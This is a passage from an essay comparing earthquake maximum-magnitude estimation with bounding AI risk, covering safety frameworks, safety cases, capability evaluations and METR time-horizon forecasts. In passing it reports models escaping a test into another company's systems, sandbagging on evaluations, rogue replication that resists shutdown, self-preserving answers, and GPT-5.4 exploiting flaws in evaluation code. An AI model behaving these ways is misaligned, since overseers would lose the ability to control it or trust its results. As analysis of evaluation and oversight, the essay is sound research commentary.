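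Mengesha proposes a public registry of response plans. A public authority would write the scenarios, and AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for what they would do, when and with what resources. The authority could then spot gaps, such as two organisations each expecting the other to act. Mengesha suggests that participants could post bonds, which they would lose if they didn't act as promised.

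In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor also argue for resilience. They doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on it, so they favour measures that would help in many possible futures, such as better software defences, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They worry that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would leave society dependent on those companies never failing. However, their own case relies partly on a forecast. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, which would give institutions time to adapt, and their case for resilience is weaker if they are wrong.

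### The argument for stopping

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), Collman, Rogero and Brewer share the distrust of forecasts but reach a very different conclusion. They wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, but the views are their own. They reviewed the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions from December 2023 to March 2025.

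Collman and colleagues compare AI development to walking through a minefield. Companies try to avoid the mines they can detect, and some work on better detectors, but they do little about mines that nobody can detect yet. Google DeepMind, for example, based its thresholds on the main "foreseeable paths" to severe harm. Collman and colleagues argue that a model might help create a dangerous pathogen through deep knowledge of biology, a general ability to learn new skills, or very good planning and delegation. A company that tests for only one of these could miss the others.

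They also object to how Anthropic handled highly persuasive AI. Anthropic recognised the danger but left it out of its commitments because it didn't yet understand the capability well enough. A developer could reasonably ignore a threat after showing that the risk is low, but not just because it doesn't understand the threat.

Collman and colleagues want companies to publish an estimate of the total risk, including from threats the companies haven't thought of, and to state how much risk they will accept. This resembles the case for probabilities, but Collman and colleagues expect an honest estimate to be so high that the company ought to stop. More layers of safeguards would not reassure them, because they don't think engineers at AI companies can devise adequate ones against a misaligned superintelligence.

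Some of their details are out of date because OpenAI and Anthropic have rewritten their frameworks. Their central complaint still holds, because no major developer has published a numerical limit on the risk of catastrophe. But the absence of an estimate doesn't show that the risk is high. Their conclusion that companies should stop depends on separate arguments about superintelligence, which a reader could reject while agreeing with everything they say about the frameworks.

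### The trouble with safety cases that stop at release

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry introduced the practice in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed it for advanced AI and sketched an example. In the example, the goal is to keep the chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below 1 in 10 million a year. The argument is that the model isn't capable enough to cause such harm, with a buffer for later improvements. This is a more careful form of capping threats at observed capabilities, because the developer has to explain why staying below the cap is safe.

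Safety engineers have since criticised how AI researchers use the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI safety cases mostly concern the decision to release a model. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design and continue to look for problems until it leaves service, not merely because it doesn't crash in tests. The field uses the term "paper safety" for a document that only confirms a decision the company has already made.

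Feakins and colleagues would start the argument before training. Developers would first try to eliminate a hazard, perhaps by changing the training data. If they couldn't, they would make it less likely or less harmful, then record the remaining risk and who had accepted it. They would continue this after release. Feakins and colleagues conclude that developers should make better safety cases, so they belong with neither the advocates of resilience nor those who want to stop. However, their method still begins with a list of hazards, so it could miss a danger that nobody listed.

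### What an AI developer could prepare

An AI developer could copy the American power-loss rule by assuming a bad situation without asking how it came about (the parallel is the author's). Its staff might assume that thieves have a copy of the model, that the misuse filters have stopped working, or that an AI agent is ignoring instructions on the company's own network, and then plan for each.

The first thing to rehearse is shutting a model down. Staff need to know who can order a shutdown at any hour, how long it takes to stop every copy, and which customers would be in trouble without the model. A hospital might need an older model to fall back on. The company must also be able to afford the interruption. Anthropic once promised to manage its finances so that it could pause training if necessary, but Collman and colleagues point out that it later removed this promise from its policy. These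 preparations don't work for an open-weight model, because the developer can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded.

Developers can also limit the damage from any one failure. When OpenAI's models escaped a test in July 2026, they reached another company's systems. Separate networks, passwords that give only narrow access, and spending caps make such an escape less harmful, whatever caused it.

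Filters can have cliff edges too. In an invented example, an attacker needs answers to ten dangerous questions, and the developer permanently closes the attacker's account the first time a filter blocks one. The table shows the attacker's chance of getting all ten answers.

| Share of dangerous questions the filter blocks | If each question is independent | If one trick works on every question |
|---|---|---|
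| 90% | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |
| 50% | about 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 20% | 11% | 80% |

In the middle column, success becomes about 100 times as likely if the filter's performance drops from 50 to 20 percent. The last column is more worrying because ten questions give no more protection than one. A developer who assumed independence would think the 90 percent filter was almost perfect.

Other people have to respond as well. If a model helps someone break into a power company, the power company needs to know whom to call, and the developer needs to know what it may disclose. Without an agreed plan, they would have to work these things out during the attack.

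Companies and governments do some of this in 2026. Anthropic delayed its new models, and Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. The European code of practice requires companies that sign it to report serious incidents, and California passed a law in 2025 requiring large developers to do so. Mengesha credits the leading developers with monitoring their models after release and naming who makes the decisions, but describes crisis management and coordination between organisations as underdeveloped. Incident reports help others learn what went wrong, but organisations still need to practise responding together.

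### Harms that nobody can undo

Resilience depends on being able to recover. Owners can clean up a flooded power station, at great cost, but nobody can recall a stolen model once it has been copied widely, and nobody could recover from human extinction. Collman and colleagues therefore argue that protecting against almost all catastrophic threats from superintelligence would not be good enough.

Mengesha largely accepts the point and agrees that prevention still matters most for existential risks. Mengesha claims only that the next dollar or hour might now do more good if spent on responding to failures.

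Advocates of resilience can also reply that many irreversible disasters would have a reversible stage. A model that has copied itself to a rented server has not yet caused a catastrophe, and the cloud provider might find it and switch it off. This is a good reply if the stage lasts long enough and somebody notices. If a model could hide its actions until nobody could stop it, the only reliable protection would be not to build it. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about which of these situations is more likely. The escape in July was recoverable, but one incident with today's models is weak evidence about much more capable ones. A company that decided to stop building such models would also need to have practised stopping.

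### Where the preparations should end

Defence in depth doesn't determine when to stop spending, because a plant owner can always buy another pump and a larger flood could always defeat it. For existing American plants, the NRC can generally require improvements beyond those needed for adequate protection only if they substantially increase safety and justify their cost. Applying that rule requires estimates of both the safety benefit and the cost, and the benefit depends partly on how likely the accident is.

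The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule from July 2026, would give a more explicit answer by classifying events by how often they are likely to begin. The NRC's *Executive Order 14300* (2026), a set of slides from a public meeting, outlines the treatment of each class. Engineers would analyse design-basis events with the traditional cautious methods. For rarer, beyond-design-basis events, they could use realistic assumptions as long as they checked for cliff edges. Events rarer still would get "no regulatory treatment" unless an existing regulation covers them, as one does for the loss of all AC power. The NRC planned to publish the final rule in December.

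This is a sensible way to divide a budget, but it uses a probability estimate to set where defence in depth ends. Supporters of the fourth view least trust anyone to rule out the events that this approach would exclude as too rare. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* reports that the agency has also proposed no longer requiring applicants to assess whether a reactor could survive the impact of a large airliner.

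Supporters can set priorities without precise probabilities by starting with measures that help in many kinds of incident. A tested way to shut down a model is useful whether the cause is theft, a broken filter or a misbehaving agent, while a filter for one family of pathogens helps with only one threat. This rule of thumb fails when one threat is much more likely or harmful than the rest, because a specialised defence may then be the better choice. A developer needs at least a rough idea of the probabilities to tell whether that is the case.

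## Can a short record show how large the largest event is?

Most planners who set a maximum earthquake size start with the largest earthquake on record. This approach failed off the north-east coast of Japan, where the official forecast expected earthquakes of magnitude 8.2 or so at most. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake of about magnitude 9 struck off the Tohoku region. The earthquake and its tsunami killed nearly 20,000 people.

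### How the Tohoku forecast turned a record into a cap

*三陸沖から房総沖にかけての地震活動の長期評価の一部改訂について* (2009) was the forecast in force at the time. It partially revised the long-term evaluation of the Japan Trench, where the Pacific plate slides under Japan, by the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a government body. The Headquarters' committee divided about 800 kilometres of the trench and the nearby sea floor into regions. Where large earthquakes seemed to repeat, the committee took the largest repeating one as the region's "characteristic" earthquake and expected the next to be about the same size. Elsewhere it relied on the few large earthquakes it knew of.

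- **Northern Sanriku** had had four large earthquakes since 1677, about 97 years apart on average. The committee expected the next to be about magnitude 8.0.
- **The strip beside the trench** had had three in 400 years that caused large tsunamis. The committee expected about 8.2, with a break some 200 kilometres long.
- **Off Fukushima** there had been one cluster in 400 years, in 1938. The committee expected about 7.4.
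- **Central Sanriku** had no known large earthquake, so the committee thought a future one quite unlikely.

The reasoning about central Sanriku was the weakest. By the rule of three, 400 years without a large earthquake are compatible with one as often as every 133 years. The area was part of the fault that ruptured in the 2011 Tohoku earthquake.

The committee knew its records were thin and warned that it had probably missed earthquakes from before the sixteenth century. It graded the reliability of each expected magnitude from A to D. A magnitude based on many similar past earthquakes got an A, while one based on seismological theory could get at most a C. The magnitude of 8.2 expected beside the trench got an A. That grade fairly reflected how well the committee knew the kind of earthquake it had in mind, but it was not a measure of whether a larger kind was possible.

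Dividing the trench into regions made the short record more misleading. A region's largest known earthquake can be its maximum only if every rupture stops at the region's edge. The committee allowed for two neighbouring regions rupturing together, in an earthquake of about magnitude 8.0. But in 2011 an area about 500 kilometres long and 200 kilometres wide ruptured (Matsuzawa, 2021, *The 2011 Tohoku-oki earthquake and the lessons learned from it*).

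Kagan and Jackson (2011), in *Tohoku earthquake*, find that the length, width and slip of a break grow in proportion. If a 200-kilometre break with magnitude 8.2 were 500 kilometres long instead, all three would be 2.5 times as large and it would release roughly 2.5³ ≈ 16 times as much energy. That would raise the magnitude by about 0.8, to 9.0.

Matsuzawa's explanation is that seismologists "overlearned" from the limited information they had. Koketsu, Yokota and colleagues point out that the national programme had identified a regular cycle of magnitude 7 to 8 earthquakes off Miyagi, but nobody had identified a longer cycle of giant ones along the trench. The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion (2021) has since revised its methods to allow for giant earthquakes and for uncertainty in the data.

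### What other researchers had expected

The committee was not unusually careless. Kagan and Jackson collected earlier estimates for the area, though some cover a slightly different stretch of coast or all the world's *subduction zones*, where one plate slides under another.

| Published | Largest magnitude | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 8.2 to 8.35 | Past earthquakes, and the age and speed of the sinking plate |
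| 1991 | 7.1 to 7.7 | Characteristic earthquakes in each region |
| 1997 | 8.5 to 8.7, give or take 0.3 | Plate motion, for subduction zones in general |
| 2001 | 8.3 (for the earthquake of 869) | The fault needed to explain an ancient tsunami |
| 2004 | 9.6 | Earthquakes worldwide and plate motion |
| 2006 | Between 7 and 8 | Historical earthquakes since 599 |
| 2007 | About 8.5 | Historical earthquakes since 1611 |
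| 2008 | 9.0 | Plate motion off Japan |

The estimates that started from local history were 8.5 or lower. One of the lowest used a history going back to 599, so even a long record did not guarantee a high enough maximum.

The 1980 estimate looked more like a physical limit. Larry Ruff and Hiroo Kanamori had noticed that giant earthquakes happened where young sea floor was sinking quickly, and the sea floor off Tohoku is old. But the world has only about five earthquakes of magnitude 9 in a century, so they had few examples, and a theory fitted to a short record can have the same gaps as the record. In 2004 a giant earthquake struck off Sumatra, where the sinking crust was also old and the theory should have ruled it out, according to Scientific American's *Japan's Giant Shock Rattles Ideas about Earthquake Behavior*.

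Plate motion was a better guide than the record of recent earthquakes. The Pacific plate moves towards Japan at roughly 8 centimetres a year, and wherever the two plates are stuck together, earthquakes must eventually release that movement. Recent earthquakes were too small and too rare to release all of it. Kagan and Jackson therefore look for the upper magnitude limit at which earthquakes of all sizes together would release the movement as fast as it builds up.

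*Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts During the Tohoku Sequence* (2012) compares the plate-motion method with one that uses only the local earthquake catalogue. Both methods estimate a *corner magnitude*, above which earthquakes become much rarer than the Gutenberg–Richter law predicts. For 1977 to 2010, when the largest local earthquake was about 7.7, the catalogue gave a corner magnitude of 7.8 and plate motion gave 9.3. Adding the 2011 earthquake raised the catalogue estimate to 10.97 but left the plate-motion estimate at 9.3.

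They made this comparison after the disaster, but the table shows that similar estimates had already been published. The method is imprecise because seismologists don't know exactly how wide the stuck zone is or how much of the movement happens without earthquakes. An error of a factor of two in either shifts the estimate by about 0.6. That is a large error for someone designing a seawall, but small enough to show that 8.2 was an unsafe upper limit.

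### Twenty earthquakes on the invented coast

The example of the invented coast shows why an earthquake catalogue is poor evidence about the largest possible magnitude. Seismologists there disagreed over whether that maximum was 8.3, 9.0 or 9.5. Suppose they have a complete 200-year record of 20 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more, the largest of which was 8.2, and that *b* = 1 as before.

If there is no cap on magnitude, each of these earthquakes has a chance of 1 − 10^(−1.2) ≈ 0.937 of being 8.2 or smaller, and the chance that all 20 are that small is 0.937^20 ≈ 27 percent. With a cap at 8.3, the chance for each one rises to 0.937/0.950 ≈ 0.986, and the chance for all 20 rises to 76 percent.

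The record therefore favours a cap at 8.3 over no cap by 0.76/0.27, or about 2.8 to 1. A seismologist who started out thinking the two equally likely should now be 74 percent confident in the cap. A small bet on the cap would be reasonable, but even after two centuries of careful records there is a 26 percent chance that no cap exists.

The same 27 percent is well above the usual 5 percent cutoff, so the test does not reject even an infinite maximum. The 95 percent confidence interval for the maximum therefore has no upper end.

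| Confidence level | Range for the largest possible magnitude |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8.2 to 8.5 |
| 70% | 8.2 to 9.3 |
| 95% | 8.2 upwards, with no limit |

Holschneider, Zöller and Hainzl (2011), in *Estimation of the maximum magnitude*, studied when an earthquake catalogue can give a finite confidence interval for the maximum magnitude, and found that at high confidence levels it usually can't. Nobody thinks an earthquake can be infinitely large, so the upper limit has to come from something other than the catalogue.

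More data would help, but very slowly. Holschneider, Zöller and colleagues (2014), in *Can we test for the maximum possible earthquake magnitude?*, worked out the best possible test of one maximum against another. By their formula, testing a cap of 8.3 against no cap on the invented coast would take about 570 years of records, with a 5 percent risk of rejecting the cap when it was right and a 5 percent risk of keeping it when it was wrong. Cutting the risk of keeping a wrong cap to 1 in 10,000 would take about 1,800 years.

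Japan has some of the best earthquake records in the world, with 180 earthquakes of magnitude 7 to 9 between 684 and 2012. Even so, there is no finite confidence interval for the maximum magnitude there above about 93 percent confidence. Holschneider and colleagues also studied north-western Switzerland and its surroundings, where earthquakes are rarer and there are four nuclear plants. Distinguishing the lowest maximum magnitude that experts had considered from the highest, with 5 percent error rates, would take about 500 to 3,700 years of records, depending on the zone.

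These results assume that earthquakes follow the Gutenberg–Richter law up to the cap. The same problem arises if the law tapers off gradually instead, because only the few largest earthquakes provide information about where the taper begins.

Engineers and insurers still ask for a maximum magnitude. *Estimating the maximum possible earthquake magnitude using extreme value methodology* (Beirlant, Kijko and colleagues, 2017) uses *extreme-value theory*, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, to estimate one for the Dutch province of Groningen. Holschneider and colleagues accept that such estimates may be good enough for users who can tolerate a fairly large chance of error, which reactor designers can't.

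Holschneider and colleagues also doubt that measurements of ground movement add much, since the satellite data cover the same short period as the earthquake record. They prefer geological evidence from long before then. They are right to warn against counting the same evidence twice, but the Tohoku figures suggest that plate motion does add something, because it gave a usable limit when the one from the local catalogue was bad.

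### The largest earthquake in the next fifty years

A building doesn't have to survive every earthquake that will ever happen, only those that happen while it stands. This makes the statistical problem easier. If earthquakes above magnitude *m*₀ arrive at a constant rate λ and there is no cap, the chance that none exceeds *m* in *T* years is

P = exp(−λ*T* × 10^(−*b*(*m* − *m*₀)))

On the invented coast, earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more occur at a rate λ of 0.1 a year, so planners should expect five in 50 years. The table gives the magnitude that the largest earthquake in that period will stay below, at three levels of confidence.

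| Confidence | If the cap is 8.3 | If there is no cap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| 95% | 8.2 | 9.0 |
| 99% | 8.3 | 9.7 |

Every figure is now finite, even without a cap. At 50 percent confidence, the planners hardly need to know whether a cap exists. At 99 percent, a cap changes the figure by 1.4 magnitudes, or more than 100 times the energy. Stating a period therefore helps people who can accept lower confidence, such as warehouse builders, more than people who need high confidence, such as reactor builders.

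Zöller, Holschneider and Hainzl (2013), in *Estimating maximum magnitude in the presence of varying magnitude of completeness*, applied this approach to Japan. They put the largest earthquake in 50 years at magnitude 9.0, with 50 percent credibility, and concluded that the size of the Tohoku earthquake should not have surprised anyone.

*The Largest Expected Earthquake Magnitudes in Japan* (2014), a fuller analysis by Zöller, Holschneider and colleagues, gives about a 20 percent chance of an earthquake of magnitude 9 or more in any 30-year period. Data that ended in 1981 gave almost the same bounds, so the result was not simply hindsight. But a 20 percent chance in 30 years is equivalent to only about 31 percent in 50 years, so the two analyses don't quite agree.

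Even the lower figure may be too high. It implies about one such earthquake every 134 years, or roughly ten since 684, but the catalogue contains only one. Old records are incomplete, but they seem unlikely to have missed nine earthquakes of that size. The claim that magnitude 9 was a serious possibility is much more reliable than the exact probability.

### When leaving out the cap is the mistake

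Analysts made the opposite error in the 1990s at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US government planned to bury nuclear waste. Because the waste stays dangerous for so long, they extended their earthquake hazard curves to annual probabilities as low as 1 in 100 million. At the lowest probabilities, the curves gave shaking stronger than many seismologists thought the rock could transmit.

The trouble came from the scatter in ground motion between similar earthquakes. Analysts usually describe this scatter with a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and the curve never reaches zero. Suppose an earthquake occurs once in 1,000 years and typically shakes a site at 0.3 *g*, or three-tenths of the acceleration of gravity. To find the shaking with a 1-in-100-million chance each year, analysts must go out to the 1-in-100,000 point of the scatter, about 4.3 standard deviations above the median. With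 a typical standard deviation of 0.65 in natural logarithms, that multiplies the shaking by 16 and gives 4.8 *g*. The increase comes entirely from extending the bell curve far past the measurements that justified it, since the earthquake is no bigger.

The strength of rock is a better basis for limiting the curve than a cutoff at three standard deviations, which would be arbitrary because few recordings lie that far out. Joe Andrews, Thomas Hanks and John Whitney calculated in 2007 that the ground at the planned repository could not move sideways faster than about 3.6 metres a second. The mean hazard curve exceeded that speed at annual probabilities below about one in a million.

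Boulders balanced on narrow bases near the site provided a separate check, because strong shaking would have knocked them over. If a boulder has stood for 10,000 years, the rule of three puts the annual chance of such shaking below about 1 in 3,300. Seismologists have to be careful with this estimate because they can't count the boulders that fell. The rock inside the mountain is about 12.8 million years old and full of cavities that extreme shaking would have damaged. Because the cavities are undamaged, the same rule puts the annual chance of extreme shaking below about 1 in 4 million, if the hazard has stayed much the same.

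Yucca Mountain is a serious objection to leaving out a cap. Leaving one out, like setting one, is an assumption about events that nobody has recorded, and there it was a bad assumption. But the evidence for a limit at Yucca Mountain came from the strength and age of rocks, and a few decades of instrument readings could not have supplied it.

### Sand, silt and older evidence

Geologists can sometimes extend an earthquake record by thousands of years. A large tsunami carries beach sand inland and leaves it as a thin layer in the mud of marshes and fields. Geologists drill cores to trace the layer, date plant remains above and below it, and use a computer model to work out how large an earthquake could have sent water that far.

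Floods leave similar evidence. Floodwater slows in caves and sheltered bends and drops its silt there, so the highest layer gives a minimum height for the flood. Hydrologists can then estimate the flow from the shape of the valley. Suppose a gauge has 100 years of readings, and the silt shows that no flood in the past 2,000 years was larger than the largest reading. The upper limit on the annual probability of a larger flood then falls from 3 percent to 0.15 percent, provided that the climate and the river channel haven't changed much.

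Sand left by past tsunamis could settle the argument on the invented coast. A single layer that only an earthquake of magnitude 8.5 or more could have left would refute the 8.3 cap, no matter how many centuries without such an earthquake had supported it. A complete 3,000-year record with no such layer would be strong evidence against the 9.0 branch, because at that branch's rate the chance of so long a gap is about 0.1 percent. This second result is harder to obtain, because geologists would have to be confident that every such tsunami left sand and that none of it had washed away.

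By 2001, geologists in Japan had studied sand from the tsunami of 869 and suggested that three tsunamis of a similar scale had struck in 3,000 years. Kagan and Jackson calculate that this count is compatible with an average interval as short as about 390 years. The sand was clear evidence that the coast faced tsunamis worse than those in its recent history. But the geologists put the earthquake of 869 at only magnitude 8.3, partly because water can run well beyond the last sand it leaves, so planners who used the sand to set a new cap would still have set it too low.

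*On the statistical analysis of maximal magnitude* explains that prehistoric earthquakes can also go into the calculation for a stated period. This is probably a better use for them, because nobody has to decide that the largest one found is the largest possible.

### What a failed test shows about an AI model

AI evaluators have no ancient sand to dig up. They do have one advantage over seismologists, who must wait for the next earthquake, because they can try harder to make a model do something dangerous. (This comparison and the others with earthquakes below are the author's own.)

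Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluators can establish only a lower bound on a model's abilities, however hard they try. Breaking into a computer shows that a model has that ability, but a model that fails might have succeeded with better tools, more training or a different prompt.

In one set of tests, GPT-4 Turbo succeeded 5 percent of the time at exploiting a common software flaw in which a program writes more data than its memory has room for. Another team gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, and it succeeded 71 percent of the time on the first attempt and every time when allowed several attempts. An evaluator who had multiplied the original score by ten as a safety margin would have guessed only 50 percent.

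The problem is less serious for misuse by people. Evaluators only need to find more of what a model can do than attackers will, not all of it. They may manage this if they can retrain the model and remove its safeguards while attackers can't, as long as nobody steals the model. Barnett and Thiergart accept this argument in principle but think the evaluations of 2024 fell well short of that standard.

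A model that pursues its own aims is harder to test. It might use abilities no human has thought to ask for, or fail a test on purpose. Evaluators would then need to find something close to the model's true limit, and there is no agreed way to tell when they have.

In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart list what has to be true before a reassuring test result counts as evidence of safety. For a model that already exists, they name three assumptions:

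- The evaluators have thought of every relevant route to harm.
- A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real, dangerous ones.
- The evaluators have brought out the model's full ability.

Forecasting a future model requires versions of all three, applied to the milder abilities that are supposed to appear first as a warning. It also requires four more:

- The warning abilities really must come before the dangerous ones.
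- The gap between them is long enough for someone to notice and act.
- The evaluators are tracking everything that makes models more capable, including better data and algorithms as well as computing power.
- Their forecasts are accurate.

Small doubts about each assumption add up. If the ten assumptions were independent and each had a 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be about 35 percent. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish and defend their assumptions, and want regulators to halt development when the defence is inadequate.

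The strict point that tests give only a lower bound on a model's abilities seems right, and the earthquake statistics support it. But a model's failure on a test is still useful evidence. A model that fails even the easy parts of an attack, after months of training and tool-building by skilled people, is unlikely to make an amateur dangerous next week. This claim covers particular attackers over a limited time, much like an estimate of the largest earthquake in the next fifty years, so an evaluator can defend it without knowing the model's ultimate limit.

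### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

A developer might test a model with a thousand questions and then release it to people who ask billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use extreme-value theory to estimate what will turn up in the larger number. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect a sample of the questions that users are likely to ask.
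2. For each question, estimate the probability *p* that the model responds in the unwanted way. Even a question that the model nearly always refuses may have a small *p*.
3. Take the ten highest probabilities and convert each to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Plotted against the logarithm of how rare such a question is, the scores lie roughly on a straight line.
4. Extend the line to the number of questions expected after release.

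On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of questions shrinks −ln *p* for the worst question by the same proportion, which is a third in this invented example.

| Number of questions | −ln *p* for the worst one | Chance that it produces the unwanted response |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 1 in 160,000 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 5.3 | 1 in 207 |
| 100,000 | 3.6 | 1 in 35 |

A tester who asked each of the first 1,000 questions once would probably see nothing wrong, but the trend in the small probabilities would still give a warning.

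Jones and colleagues tried the method on Anthropic models from 2024. For misuse, they asked for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and used 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the worst of up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 percent of the time. A few very large errors raised the average error to a factor of about 50, but a simpler statistical method averaged a factor of about 250. The simpler method also underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the new method.

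They also forecast how often different instructions from a developer would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Those forecasts were closer, typically within 5 percentage points. But answering a multiple-choice question is very different from acting on a real computer network.

Like the fifty-year earthquake forecast, the method is useful because it estimates the worst case in a stated number of questions, not the worst question anyone could ever write. Jones and colleagues could also check their forecasts by running the larger set of questions, whereas seismologists can't observe the next thousand years of earthquakes.

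They checked it only up to a thousandfold increase, though, and going from a thousand questions to a billion is a millionfold increase. They expect the line to continue, but the hazard curves at Yucca Mountain are a reason to be cautious about extending it that far. The method also assumes that users keep asking the same kinds of questions. Attackers change theirs when the old ones stop working, so a forecast based on last month's questions could be much too low.

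The line can't forecast what a new model will do, because its slope and height come from one model's responses and further training can change both. A model that lacks the knowledge to make a substance won't give working instructions however many times people ask, but its successor might do so on the first attempt. Developers have to fit a new line for each model, and can do so only after training it.

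## Will AI capabilities keep to the recorded trend?

Earthquake statistics work only if the ground keeps behaving much as it has before. That is a fair assumption about the Pacific plate, which will keep moving towards Japan whatever people do. Dam engineers can no longer assume that rain will follow past patterns, because the climate is warming. It makes no sense to assume that AI models will keep behaving much as earlier ones did, because their developers spend enormous sums making each one better than the last.

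A quantity that rises at a steady rate can still be predicted. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that growth rate holds, an evaluator can work out how capable models will be in six months and plan for that.

But the growth rate depends on which models and tasks go into the calculation. Early in 2026, METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and worked out the doubling time with each set. The last column of the table is the author's own arithmetic.

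| Models included | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | Original | 196 days | 1.9 times |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 2.1 times |
| Since 2023 | Expanded | 131 days | 2.6 times |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days | 3.2 times |
| Since 2024 | Expanded | 89 days | 4.1 times |

The rows cover many of the same models, but a worst case for the next six months based on the last row would include more than twice as much growth as one based on the first.

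### A ceiling of 13 hours and 25 minutes

In November 2025, while evaluating OpenAI's programming model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used the trend to put an upper bound on what OpenAI might build in the next six months. METR was worried about AI that would make AI researchers more than ten times as fast, and about *rogue replication*, in which an AI system obtains its own money and computers and keeps people from shutting it down.

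METR set the bound in four steps:

1. It ran the model on tasks that it had already timed people on, or whose human time it had estimated. The model's time horizon came out at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.
2. It *bootstrapped* the data, which means drawing many random samples from them, so that some tasks appeared several times in a sample and others not at all. Each sample gave a slightly different horizon for the model and a slightly different growth rate for OpenAI's models over the past few years.
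3. In each sample, it projected the growth forward from the model's horizon. It dated that horizon 60 days early, because OpenAI might have been using equally capable models internally before the release.
4. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of all the projections.

This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026. Doubling 2 hours 42 minutes every four months gives only about six and a half hours by then. METR acknowledged that there were many ways to do the projection, but believed most would give less than 20 hours. It therefore used 20 hours as its final bound, and said that confidential information from OpenAI also supported this figure.

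The 97.5 percent covers only the uncertainty inside the calculation, such as which tasks METR happened to use and how fast the earlier models had really improved. It doesn't account for a *trend break*, a change of pace that nobody could extrapolate from the old data. METR named an algorithmic breakthrough and an unusually large increase in computing power as possible causes of such a break, and said it could not rule them out. It also noted that it had been making forward projections for only about eight months.

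### Why METR thought 20 hours was still safe

METR argued only that a model with a 20-hour horizon would not be capable enough to pose either danger, not that it would be harmless in general. Its main reason was that real work is messier than a test. Agents that could solve hour-long programming problems had also made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. In early 2025, METR had found that AI tools gave experienced open-source developers little or no help, although models already had horizons of about an hour.

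If people must spend 15 percent of the original working time checking the AI's output, research can't go more than 1/0.15 ≈ 6.7 times as fast. METR thought that checking would take more than 10 percent of the time in at least some areas, so a tenfold speed-up would need AI that worked with hardly any supervision. It also expected models to succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks about a quarter as long as their 50 percent horizon, and a system trying to hide from fraud investigators would need a success rate higher than 80 percent.

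This judgement has held up fairly well. Public models have since passed 20 hours, and the largest acceleration METR has reported at any company is around twofold. The twofold and tenfold figures aren't strictly comparable, because making researchers ten times faster need not make progress ten times faster. METR later objected to Anthropic that AI could make research dangerously faster well before automating it completely, and the same objection could also be made to METR's own choice of danger level.

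### What the models of early 2026 could do

The table puts the bound beside METR's later measurements, all of them on the expanded set of tasks except the first.

| Model | Developer | Result published | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | November 2025 | 2.7 hours | 1.25 to 5.8 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | February 2026 | 6.6 hours at first | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | February 2026 | 6.5 hours at first | |
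| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | 14.5 hours, corrected in March to 12 | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | April 2026 | 5.7 hours | |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Anthropic | May 2026, from a test in March | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

METR's bound of 13 hours 25 minutes applied to OpenAI, whose measured models stayed well under it. According to Smith, in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, GPT-5.4 would have reached 13 hours if METR had counted the runs in which the model exploited flaws in the test. That would still have been just below the bound.

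The check was incomplete, though. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, among the models without a measurement, and warns against treating the page as a full record of the most capable models. The bound was also meant to cover models that OpenAI had built but not released, and nobody has published time horizons for those.

However, anyone who had used 13 hours 25 minutes as a cap on AI in general would have seen Anthropic's Mythos Preview pass it in March, a month early, on the central estimate. The interval for Mythos starts at 8.5 hours, so it may not have passed the cap.

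The change of tasks makes the comparison even harder. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55 percent on the expanded set, and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11 percent, although neither model had changed. If METR's ceiling had shifted by similar amounts, it would have been between 15 and 21 hours on the new tasks. This adjustment is the author's own and very rough. A result of "at least 16 hours" could therefore be above or below the ceiling.

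By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR were reporting time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, ten times the 2.7 hours of a year earlier. Growth at the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months would have produced a horizon of only about 9 hours. The recent rate of one doubling every four months would have produced about 22 hours, which is much closer to the reported figure.

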